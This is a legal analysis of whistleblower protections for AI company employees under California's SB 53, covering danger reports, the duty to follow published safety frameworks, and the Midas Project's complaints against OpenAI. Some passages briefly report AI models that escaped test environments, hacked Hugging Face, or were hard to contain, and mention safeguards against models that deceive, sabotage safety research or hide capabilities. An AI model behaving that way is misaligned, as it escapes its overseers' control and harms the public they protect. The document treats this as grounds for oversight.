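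The main federal decisions concern Teresa Chambers, the chief of the US Park Police, whom the Interior Department dismissed in 2004. She had told a Washington Post reporter that accidents were rising on a parkway near Washington, where two officers often patrolled instead of the recommended four. The board that hears federal employees' appeals dismissed her warnings as a disagreement about policy. In the Federal Circuit's *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2008), the appeal court held that the board had used the wrong test, and it named three factors for judging a danger:

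1. how likely the harm is;
2. how soon it may occur;
3. how serious the consequences would be.

Likelihood and timing bear on whether the danger is specific, and the consequences bear on whether it is substantial. The court added that reporting a danger that could cause harm only under "speculative or improbable conditions" should not earn protection. It also quoted two examples from the Senate committee that considered the original law. A Nuclear Regulatory Commission engineer's allegation that a reactor's cooling system is inadequate would count, but an Environmental Protection Agency employee's general complaint that the agency does too little for the environment would not.

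The case returned to the Federal Circuit two years later, and in *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2010) the court ruled that the remark about the parkway was protected. The increase in traffic accidents was a serious danger that had already occurred, and Chambers had identified its cause. The court also repeated that a safety warning does not lose protection because it involves a policy dispute. That helps AI employees, since a company will nearly always describe releasing a model as a judgement call.

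Under SB 53, whistleblowers should rarely struggle to show that a danger is "substantial". The Merit Systems Protection Board, which had ruled against Chambers, has treated the risk of bodily injury to hospital staff as serious enough, and a catastrophic risk involves at least 51 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The dispute will be over whether the danger is "specific". The 2010 opinion describes the successful cases as those with evidence of past harm or of detailed circumstances that made harm likely. In one, a body armour designer warned that real mines were far more powerful than those the Army had told him to design for. An AI tester has much the same complaint if she finds that her company has tested its safeguards only against unskilled attackers and that skilled ones get through.

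A California court would have good reason to consult these decisions. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) based its discussion of AI whistleblowers on the federal act, and SB 53's findings praise the principles that the report's working group recommended. But federal rulings on a federal statute do not bind state courts, and the Legislature told courts to read SB 53 liberally. Also, a catastrophic risk must already be foreseeable and material, so a court that then required the harm to be likely and close would be testing probability twice.

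New York's general whistleblower law, section 740 of its Labor Law, is the other comparison. It has protected reports of lawful dangers only since January 2022, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Significantly Expands Whistleblower Protections Under Section 740* (2022). Older decisions need care because they applied the previous text, reproduced in Bond, Schoeneck & King's *Old Labor Law Section 740*. Apart from health care fraud, that text protected a report to a supervisor or public body only if a violation of law itself created the danger. Judges routinely dismissed claims under it when the violation created no specific danger to public health, according to an opinion the New York Courts published in 2025. Those employees lost because they were reporting things like tax evasion, so their cases are little help in deciding how specific a warning about an AI model has to be. According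 to the Public Press, New York decided to rely on the current, broader section 740 to protect AI employees alongside its own AI safety law, the RAISE Act.

### "Reasonable cause to believe"

Under the act, an employee needs only reasonable cause to believe that a large enough risk exists, and she can be wrong. Tracy Rosenberg's complaint that an employee would need a crystal ball assumes that the employee must "demonstrably prove" how much damage the risk would cause, which the act does not require.

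Federal courts ask whether a disinterested observer who knew the essential facts, including those the employee could readily have found out, could reasonably reach her conclusion. If a colleague had rerun the engineer's test and found a mistake, and the result was in a shared folder, the company could fairly ask why she had not looked. An employee's expertise also helps her. In Chambers's case, the court relied on her experience in public safety and her knowledge of the parks she policed.

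*AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026) proposes changing the legal test to what a reasonable person with similar expertise would believe in the same circumstances. This would suit AI because a test result that means nothing to a lay juror may alarm anyone who evaluates models for a living, as most covered employees do.

The employee must reasonably believe that the danger is a "catastrophic risk," so her protection should also cover reasonable mistakes about whether it fits the legal definition. For example, if she reports an attack that she reasonably thinks ran without human oversight, she should keep her protection even if somebody was supervising it. But an employee who knows that a danger involves ordinary explosives has little excuse for believing that it involves a chemical weapon.

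### A small chance of a very large harm

Suppose the engineer's team estimates a 2% chance that a model now in use will help somebody kill 10,000 people over the next year. The first test under the act is whether there is a foreseeable and material risk of more than 50 casualties, not whether the expected toll, here 200 deaths, exceeds 50. Few people would call a reasoned 2% chance of 10,000 deaths immaterial.

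The second step is to show that the danger is specific, and the *Chambers* decisions give the company an argument that it is not. A 2% chance is not "likely", and a lawyer could call the conditions for harm improbable. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, sees this difficulty in a federal law for government contractors that also uses the phrase "substantial and specific danger". She notes that the nature and timing of AI risks are hard to determine in advance and that experts disagree widely about them, so such a danger may be hard to prove.

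The Senate committee's nuclear example is a good answer. Hastings-Woodhouse reports that US regulators expect reactor designs to show less than one large core meltdown in 10,000 years. Suppose the inadequate cooling system raised the chance of a meltdown to ten times that limit. The chance in any year would still be only one in 1,000, a twentieth of the engineer's 2%, but the committee plainly meant to protect the person who reported it. The danger was specific because that person could point to the defect on the day of the report, even though a meltdown remained unlikely.

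The same approach should work for AI. An employee describes a specific danger by reporting that a named safeguard fails in a third of tests, that the model then gives correct instructions for a particular pathogen, and that the company plans no fix, even if an attack is improbable. A 2% risk estimate with no explanation of how the deaths would happen is not specific enough. An employee should therefore describe the defect first, then give the probability and the reasoning behind it. A court could still follow the stricter language in *Chambers*, but if it required probable harm, almost no employee who reported a danger would be protected until a disaster was close.

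### Four more cases

The Institute for Law & AI objects that a risk of 49 deaths seems not to be serious enough to report. That is right if 49 casualties is the most that could happen, but it seldom will be. The threshold covers people killed or seriously injured, and on the natural reading the two add up, so an incident that kills 49 people and seriously injures two meets it. A one-in-ten chance of 490 deaths also easily meets it, although the expected (average) toll is 49. The Institute's broader complaint still stands, since New York's law can protect a report of serious danger to one person.

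Suppose an unsupervised agent could steal $900 million from a payments company, and news of the theft would wipe another $5 billion off the company's shares. The lost share value does not count, so the loss is below the $1 billion threshold unless the employee has reason to think the theft itself could exceed that amount.

An employee who reports the risk of a $2 billion theft might not be protected. The risk would be catastrophic under the statute, but the danger must also be one to "public health or safety", and a company could argue that a purely financial loss threatens neither. The employee could reply that this would make the $1 billion threshold pointless. The company would answer that the threshold still has a use in the definition of a critical safety incident. Courts must read the statute liberally, which supports the employee's reading, but her case would be stronger if she could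 show how the theft would harm people, for example by stopping wages or hospital payments.

SB 53 excludes cyberattacks carried out with meaningful human "oversight, intervention, or supervision". The Institute reads this as excluding any attack that a human directs, however large, but the text doesn't go quite that far. A person who gives an AI agent a target and leaves it to work for three days has directed the attack without overseeing much of it, and an employee could reasonably believe that the act covers such an attack. The act would not cover an attack in which a criminal group reviews each step, even if the target is a hospital network and hundreds might die. The spring 2025 draft was broader. According to the Institute's guide, it listed cyberattacks separately from crimes committed with "limited human intervention".

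Section 1102.5 may help after an attack, because hacking is a crime, as theft was in the Cardenas case, but it does not help an employee who fears that unidentified criminals will misuse the model next year.

**A general belief that a model is unsafe.** Axios reported on 24 November 2026 that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models, which had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. It doesn't matter that the models are unreleased. But a covered employee who told the Attorney General only that she and her colleagues thought a model was unsafe would be in much the same position as the critic at the Environmental Protection Agency. Wide agreement among experts is some evidence that a belief is reasonable, but it doesn't identify the danger.

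If the employee is worried only about release, she would also need evidence that the company intends to release the model, because keeping it in-house does not yet expose the public to that danger. She could instead report the danger of internal use, and Anthropic's statement to Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe would support her. Her report would be strongest if it gave the facts behind her general worry, such as which model got out of which test environment, what it did there, whether it still has access to important systems, and how its escape could lead to mass casualties. Without facts that make the danger specific, she probably has no protection for reporting it. If she also knows that a large developer has broken a commitment in its published framework, she can report that without showing any danger.

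### Proposals to reword the test

The Institute for Law & AI has collected several laws and bills with simpler tests, including an Illinois statute and a 2025 Colorado bill. The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which has not become law, uses wording close to the federal standard but, as the Institute explains, concerns a company's failure to respond appropriately to a danger.

| Law or bill | What the employee must believe | The danger | Minimum harm |
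|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Reasonable cause | Specific and substantial, resulting from a catastrophic risk | More than 50 casualties or $1 billion, in a single incident of a listed kind |
| Whistleblower Protection Act (federal employees) | Reasonable belief | Substantial and specific, to public health or safety | None stated |
| New York section 740 | Reasonable belief | Substantial and specific, to public health or safety | None stated |
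| Illinois statute | Good-faith belief | Substantial and specific, to employees, public health or safety | None stated |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (bill) | Reasonable belief | Substantial and specific, to public safety, public health or national security | None stated |
| Colorado HB25-1212 (bill) | Reasonable cause | A substantial risk to public safety or security | None stated |

Tech Policy Press' *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right on Its First Try* argues that the federal bill is considerably broader than SB 53 and better suited to uncertain AI risks. It is certainly broader, because an employee worried about conventional explosives, poisoned patients or a $900 million theft would no longer lose protection over the size or kind of harm. The theft would still have to endanger public safety or national security. But the bill keeps the word "specific", so an employee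 with a 2% risk estimate or a general sense of alarm would face the same arguments as in California.

Ganz and Koch would prefer New York's wording. As a fallback, they would accept California's numerical thresholds without the list of three kinds of model conduct. That is the smallest change that would cover the bomb, the drug error and the hackers who supervise their own attack, and it would keep the high threshold that industry groups would presumably want.

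Two proposals go further and address uncertainty. Wilson, Gibson and colleagues (2025), in *Whistleblower protections for AI employees*, would protect reports of a "significant risk to public welfare" and interpret reasonable belief broadly enough to cover honest mistakes. Hastings-Woodhouse describes a proposal by H. Wu to protect anyone who reasonably believes that a disclosure would make a catastrophe less likely. Wu's test would easily cover the 2% case, but it may be too broad. Telling a regulator almost anything about a powerful model could make a catastrophe slightly less likely, so a company would have little idea which disclosures it had to tolerate.

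Colorado's phrase, "substantial risk", would let an employee report a small chance of enormous harm without arguing that the harm is likely or will happen soon, and it would still exclude trivial worries. California could adopt the phrase and keep the rest of its own definition, including the 50-casualty threshold.

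## How a company's published safety framework becomes a reportable rule

An employee can make a violation report if she has reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the Transparency chapter. She doesn't have to show that anyone is in danger or estimate how many people a model might hurt. A large frontier developer breaks the chapter whenever it breaks its own published framework, so the commitments in that framework work much like regulations.

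### From company policy to state law

The California Legislature made this connection through four provisions.

1. Section 22757.12(a) of the Business and Professions Code requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework.
2. Section 22757.15 imposes a civil penalty on a large frontier developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework".
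3. Section 1107.1(a)(2) of the Labor Code protects a covered employee who reports that the developer has violated the Transparency chapter, which contains both of those sections.
4. Section 1102.5 protects any employee who reports a violation of a state statute, and Section 1107.1(j) confirms that this includes violations of the Transparency chapter.

The words "comply with" matter most, because a company required only to write and publish a framework could have posted one and ignored it.

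If managers at an AI company skipped a promised safety review in 2024, they broke only company policy. SB 53's findings describe the major developers' frameworks of that period as "voluntarily" adopted. Since 1 January 2026, skipping the same review has also broken state law if a large frontier developer promised it in its published framework, even if the wording of the promise has not changed. If the company promised the review only in an internal manual, skipping it usually still breaks only company policy.

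The third provision covers violations of the whole chapter, including a company's duty to comply with its framework. The Institute for Law & AI lists failure to comply with a framework among the violations that any employee can report. An employer might argue that skipping a test isn't reportable because it isn't a failure to disclose anything, and cite the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, whose summary of the bill described reportable violations as those of a requirement "related to the disclosure regime". But that paraphrase was loose, and a court has no reason to prefer it to the enacted text.

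The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times in 2026, according to *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026). In May, OpenAI had published a Frontier Governance Framework that committed it to assessing each new model in four categories of risk (cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control) and assigning a tier from one to three in each. It then released GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra without publishing any tiers. OpenAI said it was "confident" in its compliance. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, said of AI companies that under the law it's "totally up to them to choose what the rules are", but that they must then follow them.

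The dispute also raises the question of which document is binding. OpenAI assessed the new models under its older Preparedness Framework, which it calls the foundation of its approach. The act defines a framework as documented protocols to manage, assess and mitigate catastrophic risks, so an employee could argue that the older policy counts too. OpenAI could reply that the act requires one framework covering a set list of subjects, and that it published the newer document to meet that requirement. That reply is probably right unless the newer document adopts the older one, so an employee should look first for a broken promise in the document published to comply with SB 53.

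Companies can also promise more than the act requires. Harmful manipulation, one of OpenAI's four categories, isn't among the three kinds of model conduct in the act's definition of catastrophic risk. OpenAI could argue that a broken promise about manipulation is outside the law, because the act defines a framework as covering catastrophic risk. But the act requires companies to follow their frameworks and makes no exception for parts they didn't have to write. An employee who reported the breach would probably be protected either way, because she needs only reasonable cause to believe that the company broke the law.

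### A violation needs no casualties

Suppose two people work at the same large frontier developer. One fears that a model will cause an accident that could kill 49 people and injure nobody else. If the company has broken no law or promise, this employee has no protection, because the harm falls short of the catastrophic threshold. The other employee, who knows that the company skipped a promised evaluation of a model that may well be harmless, is protected whatever her job is.

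An employee may report even a trivial breach. For example, a frontier developer violates the Transparency chapter if its report on a new model omits the list of supported languages. Severity affects the size of the penalty, but the act sets no minimum severity for a report. A hospital drug error that poisons 80 patients, by contrast, is probably not reportable as a danger.

Protecting employees who report that a company broke its own published framework makes some sense, even if it looks perverse, because an employee can know whether the company ran a test without having to predict a catastrophe. The industry groups that opposed SB 53 wanted whistleblower laws tied to illegal acts so that everyone would know what counted, and protecting reports of violations comes close to that.

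When an employee reports a violation of her company's safety framework, her protection depends on what the company chose to promise. A company with a detailed framework therefore gives its staff more to report than a company with a vague one. Bullock and Arnold warned in 2025 that tying protection to company policies would reward companies for having weak ones. SB 53 avoids this problem for reports of danger, which don't depend on any policy.

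### The ten subjects

Section 22757.12(a) lists ten subjects that every framework must address. The right-hand column gives invented examples of promises an employee might find under each.

| | Subject | Example of a promise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Incorporating national standards, international standards and industry-consensus best practices | Follow a named federal security standard |
| 2 | Defining and assessing thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk | Test each new model for help with pathogens and treat a certain score as dangerous |
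| 3 | Applying mitigations based on those assessments | Block such help before releasing any model that reaches the score |
| 4 | Reviewing assessments and mitigations when deciding to deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company | Have a safety committee approve each release |
| 5 | Using third parties to assess risks and mitigations | Have an outside laboratory repeat the pathogen tests |
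| 6 | Revisiting and updating the framework, and deciding when a modified model needs a new public report | Review the framework after every serious incident |
| 7 | Securing unreleased model weights against modification or transfer | Require two people to approve any copy |
| 8 | Identifying and responding to critical safety incidents | Keep a response team on call |
| 9 | Governing the company internally so that all this happens | Have the head of safety report to the board each quarter |
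| 10 | Assessing and managing catastrophic risk from internal use, including models that get round oversight | Monitor every internal agent that can reach the company's servers |

Under the ninth subject, employees can report organisational failures as well as testing failures. If a company promised that its head of safety would report to the board and then left the job empty for a year, a personnel manager could report it.

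Subjects four, seven and ten cover unreleased models. OpenAI had no duty to notify the state when its models hacked Hugging Face, so an employee could not have reported the company for failing to do so. But if OpenAI's framework promised to contain or monitor models during testing, and she had reasonable cause to believe the company had broken that promise, she could have reported the breach.

The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (2026) reports that OpenAI wants SB 53 to require developers to monitor models for potential serious incidents during training and evaluation. Currently, only companies that promise such monitoring have to do it. The law is especially weak on training because it defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations. A company could argue that its framework doesn't have to cover a model until the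 training run passes that threshold.

### No minimum standard of safety

A framework must describe how the developer "approaches" each subject. The Assembly committee's analysis states that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" and requires developers only to explain "whether and how" they assess and manage catastrophic risks. On that reading, a company could satisfy the fifth subject, the use of outside evaluators, by writing that it doesn't use any. If it then released a model that no outsider had tested, its staff would have no violation of the framework to report.

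SB 53 still sets some minimum requirements for a framework's content. A framework that omitted one of the ten subjects would break the law, and an employee could find the omission on the company's website and report it. A company also couldn't comply by stating that it does nothing on each subject, because a framework has to contain protocols to manage, assess and mitigate catastrophic risks. The law's findings call for "standardized, and objective reporting", which supports asking for real detail. But none of this lets a court or an employee object that the company's danger threshold is too high or that its tests are too easy.

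Ziosi and colleagues describe this as deliberate. Companies hold much of the technical expertise and AI changes quickly, so SB 53 relies on them to design their own practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies check their claims. According to the researchers' Carnegie report, California still has to decide, among other things, how detailed the frameworks should be.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on media reports, whistleblower tips and the Attorney General's suspicions. The law's text supports this objection. OES must review the incident reports that developers send it, but the chapter doesn't provide for OES or the Attorney General to routinely inspect whether a company ran the tests it promised, and the Legislature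 dropped the plan for independent audits. An employee will often be the only person able to say that a company didn't do the internal work it promised.

State officials now want California to set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. Their recommendations, published on 18 November 2026 and summarised in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), are not yet law. If the Legislature adopts them, an employee will be able to report a company for falling below the state's standard, even if the company has kept all its own promises.

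### Changing the promise

A large frontier developer must review its framework at least once a year and update it "as appropriate". It may also weaken the framework. If a change is material, the developer must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. The act doesn't require the justification to be sound, and the developer doesn't have to announce smaller changes.

The 30-day period for publishing changes makes it unclear which framework applies in the meantime. Suppose a company decides on 1 March to drop its pathogen review, releases a model without it on 5 March and publishes the new framework on 30 March. The company could argue that the new framework was already in force on the day of release. An employee could argue that the old version applied until the company replaced it on its website, because the framework is by law a published document. Her reading fits the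 purpose of the act better, since otherwise the public would be relying for a month on a promise the company had already withdrawn. The text is unclear on this point, but it gives her reasonable cause to report the release. Failing to publish the new framework by early April would be a separate violation.

A developer may redact a published document where necessary to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe and justify what it removed, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the full text for five years. A redacted promise is still part of the framework, so an employee who has seen the full version can report a breach that the public could not detect from the published one. She could also report a redaction that only hides something embarrassing.

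### The chapter's other duties

The framework is one of several duties in the Transparency chapter, and an employee can report a breach of any of them.

| Duty | Timing | Who must comply |
|---|---|---|
| Write, implement, comply with and publish a framework | Continuous | Large frontier developers |
| Review the framework | At least once a year | Large frontier developers |
| Publish a materially changed framework and a justification | Within 30 days of the change | Large frontier developers |
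| Publish a basic transparency report on a new or substantially modified frontier model | Before or at deployment | All frontier developers |
| Add summaries of catastrophic risk assessments, their results, the role of outside evaluators and other steps taken under the framework | Before or at deployment | Large frontier developers |
| Send OES summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule notified to OES | Large frontier developers |
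| Report a critical safety incident to OES | Within 15 days of discovering it | All frontier developers |
| Tell an appropriate authority if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | Within 24 hours of discovering the risk | All frontier developers |
| Make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk | At all times | All frontier developers |
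| Make no materially false or misleading statement about implementing or complying with its framework | At all times | Large frontier developers |
| Describe and justify redactions, and keep the full text | On publication, then for five years | Any frontier developer that redacts |

The basic transparency report contains little about safety. It gives the developer's website, a way to contact the company, and the model's release date, languages, kinds of output, intended uses and any general restrictions on use. Large developers must add summaries, which contain the information about risk. A company may put all of this information in a system card, the longer technical document that many developers already publish with a model.

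The missing OpenAI tiers show how the duty to summarise assessment results overlaps with the duty to follow the framework. If OpenAI assigned the tiers but didn't publish them, it may have followed its framework but failed to summarise its results. If it never assigned them, it didn't follow its framework. Outsiders can't tell which happened, but an employee who worked on the assessments could, and she could report either failure.

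The duty applies only when a company deploys a model, which means making it available to a third party for something other than developing or evaluating it.

Large developers must send OES a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, so a company that carries out no assessments has nothing to summarise. The tenth subject a framework must cover, risk from internal use, partly closes this gap. Once a company has promised in its framework to assess that risk, an employee can report that it didn't, even though the empty summary breaks no rule.

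A developer must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it, although the committee's synopsis counts the 15 days from the incident itself. The act doesn't define discovery. If the person whose job is to detect incidents has found one, the company has a weak case for saying that it didn't know.

When a critical safety incident poses an imminent danger, the company has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, and 15 days to report to OES. A missing OES report after one day therefore doesn't prove a violation, although the Institute for Law & AI suggests that employees can go to the Attorney General at that point. An employee who finds no OES report on the second day should, if she can, find out whether the company told another authority. The Institute is right that the 24-hour rule rarely applies before someone has been hurt, because most kinds of critical safety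 incident require actual harm.

OES may also designate a federal reporting rule that is at least as strict as California's and let companies follow it instead. A company that chose the federal rule and then broke it would violate the Transparency chapter, so its employees could report the breach under California law.

### False or misleading statements

SB 53 bars every frontier developer from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models or about how it manages that risk. Only the ban on false claims about a company's own framework is limited to large frontier developers. The Institute for Law & AI describes the ban on false statements as binding large frontier developers, which omits the smaller ones covered by the general ban.

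Both halves cover statements made outside official documents. A chief executive's remark in an interview, a blog post or a letter to a customer can violate the act if it is materially false or misleading.

The September 2025 amendments added an exception for a statement that was "made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances". Suppose the chief executive tells a journalist that the company ran every promised test on its new model, but the engineer knows the pathogen review never took place. If the chief executive relied on a report from the safety team that looked complete, the exception probably covers him. The skipped review is still a violation, since the duty to comply with a framework has no such exception. If the engineer then tells her managers the truth and the company repeats the claim, it will have trouble showing good faith.

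She doesn't have to prove what the chief executive knew to be protected, but her belief that the statement broke the law has to be reasonable on the facts she has. If she knows he was honestly misinformed, a report about the skipped review would be more likely to be protected than one about his statement.

### A breach that has not happened yet

Suppose the engineer learns on Monday that her company will release the model on Friday without the review. Section 1107.1(a)(2) protects a report that the developer "has violated" the Transparency chapter, so the company could argue that a report made on Monday is not protected because no violation has happened yet. Waiting until the release would remove that legal doubt, but it would then be too late to stop the release.

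Her best answer comes from the word "implement". A company that has cancelled a review, or reassigned the people who would carry it out, has arguably stopped implementing its framework before it releases anything. The plan may also involve an earlier breach. If the framework requires a safety committee to approve any exception and nobody has asked the committee, she can report that on Monday.

Federal whistleblower law can protect employees who report a violation they reasonably believe is imminent, as the Federal Circuit held in *Reid v. MSPB* (2007). Robena Reid, an economist at the Federal Transit Administration, said a manager had told her to prepare papers justifying the award of a contract to one large company without competition. She warned her superiors that this would break procurement rules, and the contract never went ahead. The Merit Systems Protection Board dismissed her case,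 partly because no violation had occurred. The Federal Circuit reversed, agreeing with an earlier board ruling that requiring a violation to have occurred would force employees to speak without protection or risk sharing responsibility for the breach.

The court added that a "mere thought, suggestion, or discussion" of a possible violation does not justify a complaint. An engineer with a written order to release on Friday would have much stronger grounds for a complaint than one who had heard a manager wonder aloud whether the review was worth the delay.

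*Reid* is an imperfect analogy because SB 53 is worded differently. The federal act covers information that "evidences" a violation, which leaves more room for a future violation than SB 53's "has violated" does. The California Labor Code's *Section 1102.5* (2024) is closer to the federal wording because it covers information that discloses a violation. An employer could still point to its phrase "correct the violation or noncompliance", which fits a breach that already exists. The instruction to read SB 53 liberally favours the engineer but doesn't guarantee that she would win.

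Section 1102.5 also lets an employee refuse to take part in an activity that would result in a violation, according to a notice to California workers reproduced in CSUDH's *whistleblower protection act*. If her managers ask her to approve Friday's release, she can decline. Refusing is riskier than reporting in one respect, because under the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 4603. Whistleblower Protection*, a model jury instruction, the judge in a refusal case tells the jury that the activity would have been unlawful. An engineer who reasonably but wrongly thought the framework required the review might therefore be protected for reporting its omission but not for refusing to approve the release.

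The same notice explains that the law protects employees whose employer believes they will blow the whistle in future. This would protect her if the company fired her on Wednesday because it expected her to report on Friday. The jury instruction cites a 2013 decision, *Rope v. Auto-Chlor System*, that found no liability for this kind of pre-emptive retaliation under the law's previous text. SB 53's own ban covers retaliation "for disclosing" information, so even a covered employee may need Section 1102.5 here.

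A covered employee can also make a danger report on Monday if the release would pose a catastrophic danger, because that clause covers future dangers. For everyone else, the Legislature could remove the doubt by adding "or is about to violate" to Section 1107.1(a)(2) and matching words to Section 1102.5.

### Frameworks from smaller developers

If a frontier developer below the revenue threshold publishes a framework and then breaks it, it has violated only its own company policy. The framework still has some legal value to an employee, mostly through the ban on false statements.

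A small developer that writes "we test every model for help with pathogens" while skipping the tests has made a false statement about how it manages catastrophic risk, and any employee can report it. If the developer wrote "we plan to test every model" and meant it, the statement was true, and the developer hasn't broken the law by changing its mind. It is harder to say whether a company breaks the law by leaving an honest description on its website after dropping the tests. An employee could argue that the company is still making the statement for as long as the page stays up, and the company would answer that it made the statement once, in good faith. The employee would have a much easier case if the company repeated the claim in a later model's transparency report or in a pitch to investors.

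At a large developer she wouldn't need to argue about any of this, because the skipped test would be a violation by itself.

A framework can also support a danger report. If a small company has written in its framework that a certain test score marks a model as dangerous, and its new model exceeds that score, a covered employee can cite the company's own judgement as a reason for believing the model is dangerous.

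Section 22757.15 imposes penalties only on large frontier developers, so a smaller developer that lies about its tests faces no penalty under the Transparency chapter. Both whistleblower laws still protect its employees, because that protection depends on whether there is a violation, not on whether the state can fine anyone for it.

The revenue test uses the preceding calendar year, so a small developer that first passes $500 million in 2026 becomes a large frontier developer on 1 January 2027. From that day it must have a published framework and comply with it. Until then it can delete its most demanding promises without telling anyone, because it has no duty yet to publish and justify changes.

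## Judging whether a framework has been broken

An employee who suspects that her company has broken its framework has to compare the published document with what her colleagues did. This is hard because frameworks mix firm promises with aims and loose descriptions, companies revise them, and at least two companies keep a second safety policy that may not bind them under SB 53.

### A method for reading a framework

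The comparison takes five steps.

1. Find the version in force on the day of the conduct, which may not be the version on the website on the day of the report. A saved and dated copy of the public document helps.
2. Separate the firm sentences from the rest. A company commits itself when it writes that it "will" do something, or that something happens "before deployment". It keeps its options open with "may" or "as appropriate".
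3. Identify what triggers the promise, such as a release or a test score, and check that it has happened.
4. Compare the promise with what the company did. An insider usually knows more here than anyone outside.
5. Look for a published change. The company has 30 days to publish a material one with a justification, so a missing update on the day after a release proves little.

Identifying the commitments in a framework takes some care, because frameworks often describe what a company does, not what it will do. A sentence such as "We encrypt model weights" should count as a promise to encrypt them, though a company might argue that it only describes current practice. The duty to comply with a framework would be empty if descriptions weren't binding.

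### Two documents at one company

Finding the right document can be difficult, because many developers had safety policies before the law existed. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, lists twelve of these, including those of Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI.

Anthropic and OpenAI each publish a legal compliance framework separate from their voluntary policy. According to Bloomberg Law, Anthropic's compliance framework, from December 2025, covers cyberattacks, biological and nuclear threats, loss of control and incident response. Its voluntary policy is the older Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI followed in May 2026 with its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it identifies as its "Frontier AI Framework" under the California act. This mostly settles which of OpenAI's two policies is binding. The best evidence that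 the older Preparedness Framework is also binding is OpenAI's remark that the two "together describe OpenAI's practices", but OpenAI uses the older policy partly for practices that go beyond the law.

The distinction matters because OpenAI still makes its best-known decisions under the older policy. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that its Astra model had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity under the Preparedness Framework. The legal framework has no Critical level. Its highest level, Tier 3, is described similarly, as a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. An employee could treat the Critical rating as good evidence that Astra belongs in Tier 3, but she could not assume that the safeguards OpenAI attaches to Critical models are binding.

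When OpenAI revised the Preparedness Framework in 2025, it wrote that the framework's capability levels "map to specific operational commitments". The binding legal framework's section on safety mitigations promises "appropriate" safeguards but doesn't assign particular ones to any tier. The binding document is therefore weaker on what the company must do once a model becomes dangerous, the question an employee is most likely to care about.

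The wording of OpenAI's framework also weakens one of the accusations against the company. The Midas Project objected that OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra without publishing risk tiers in four categories. The framework defines tiers in only three of them, because OpenAI calls its approach to harmful manipulation "exploratory". It also promises to estimate risks by tier only "where appropriate and practicable". OpenAI's separate statutory duty to publish summaries of its risk assessments has no such qualification.

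### Firm and loose phrases

The table applies the method to some of the sentences in OpenAI's legal framework.

| What OpenAI wrote | Trigger | What would break it |
|---|---|---|
| Before deployment, covered models "undergo a suite of scalable evaluations" | Deploying a covered model | Releasing the model without the evaluations |
| "We document a justification" for accepting a model's risks | Deciding that the risks are acceptable | Nobody wrote the justification |
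| A model whose remaining risk is above acceptable levels "is not deployed unless" further measures sufficiently reduce it | OpenAI's own finding that the risk is too high | Releasing the model anyway |
| Encryption protects unreleased model weights "at rest and in transit" | None, since the promise is continuous | Keeping an unencrypted copy |
| Risk assessment "may take place throughout a model's lifecycle" | None | Almost nothing |
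| OpenAI "implements appropriate safety mitigations" | Unclear | Having no mitigations, or none that anybody could defend |

Under the sentence about acceptable risk, OpenAI decides what level of risk is acceptable, and an employee can't report it for choosing a high level. But once the company has judged that a model exceeds that level, releasing the model without further measures breaks the framework. The best evidence of this is an internal document in which someone with authority recorded that judgement.

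A company's description of its past good behaviour is also easy to mistake for a promise. OpenAI writes that "out of an abundance of caution" it has treated some models as crossing a danger threshold when it couldn't rule that out. An employee who saw the company treat a later model as below the threshold, despite similar doubt, could cite that sentence in a violation report, but it wouldn't be enough by itself to support the report.

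Frameworks also differ in how much detail they give on the same subject, which affects what an employee can check. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies against 65 criteria, including whether they had a dedicated executive in charge of risk. On that criterion, Anthropic scored 75% for documenting a similar position in detail, and Microsoft scored 25% because it mentioned a related role without describing it. If each company sidelined the person in that role, an Anthropic employee could compare the documented duties with what the person was allowed to do, but a Microsoft employee would have little to compare. These 2025 scores cover policies that companies had adopted voluntarily, so an employee today would need to find the equivalent passage in the binding document.

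### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public test of the method came about five weeks after SB 53 took effect. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was the first model to reach the "High" level for cybersecurity under the Preparedness Framework, which means OpenAI thought it could help cause significant harm through hacking.

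The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking that framework. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the framework requires special safeguards for models with high cybersecurity risk, to stop them from going rogue, for example by deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before release.

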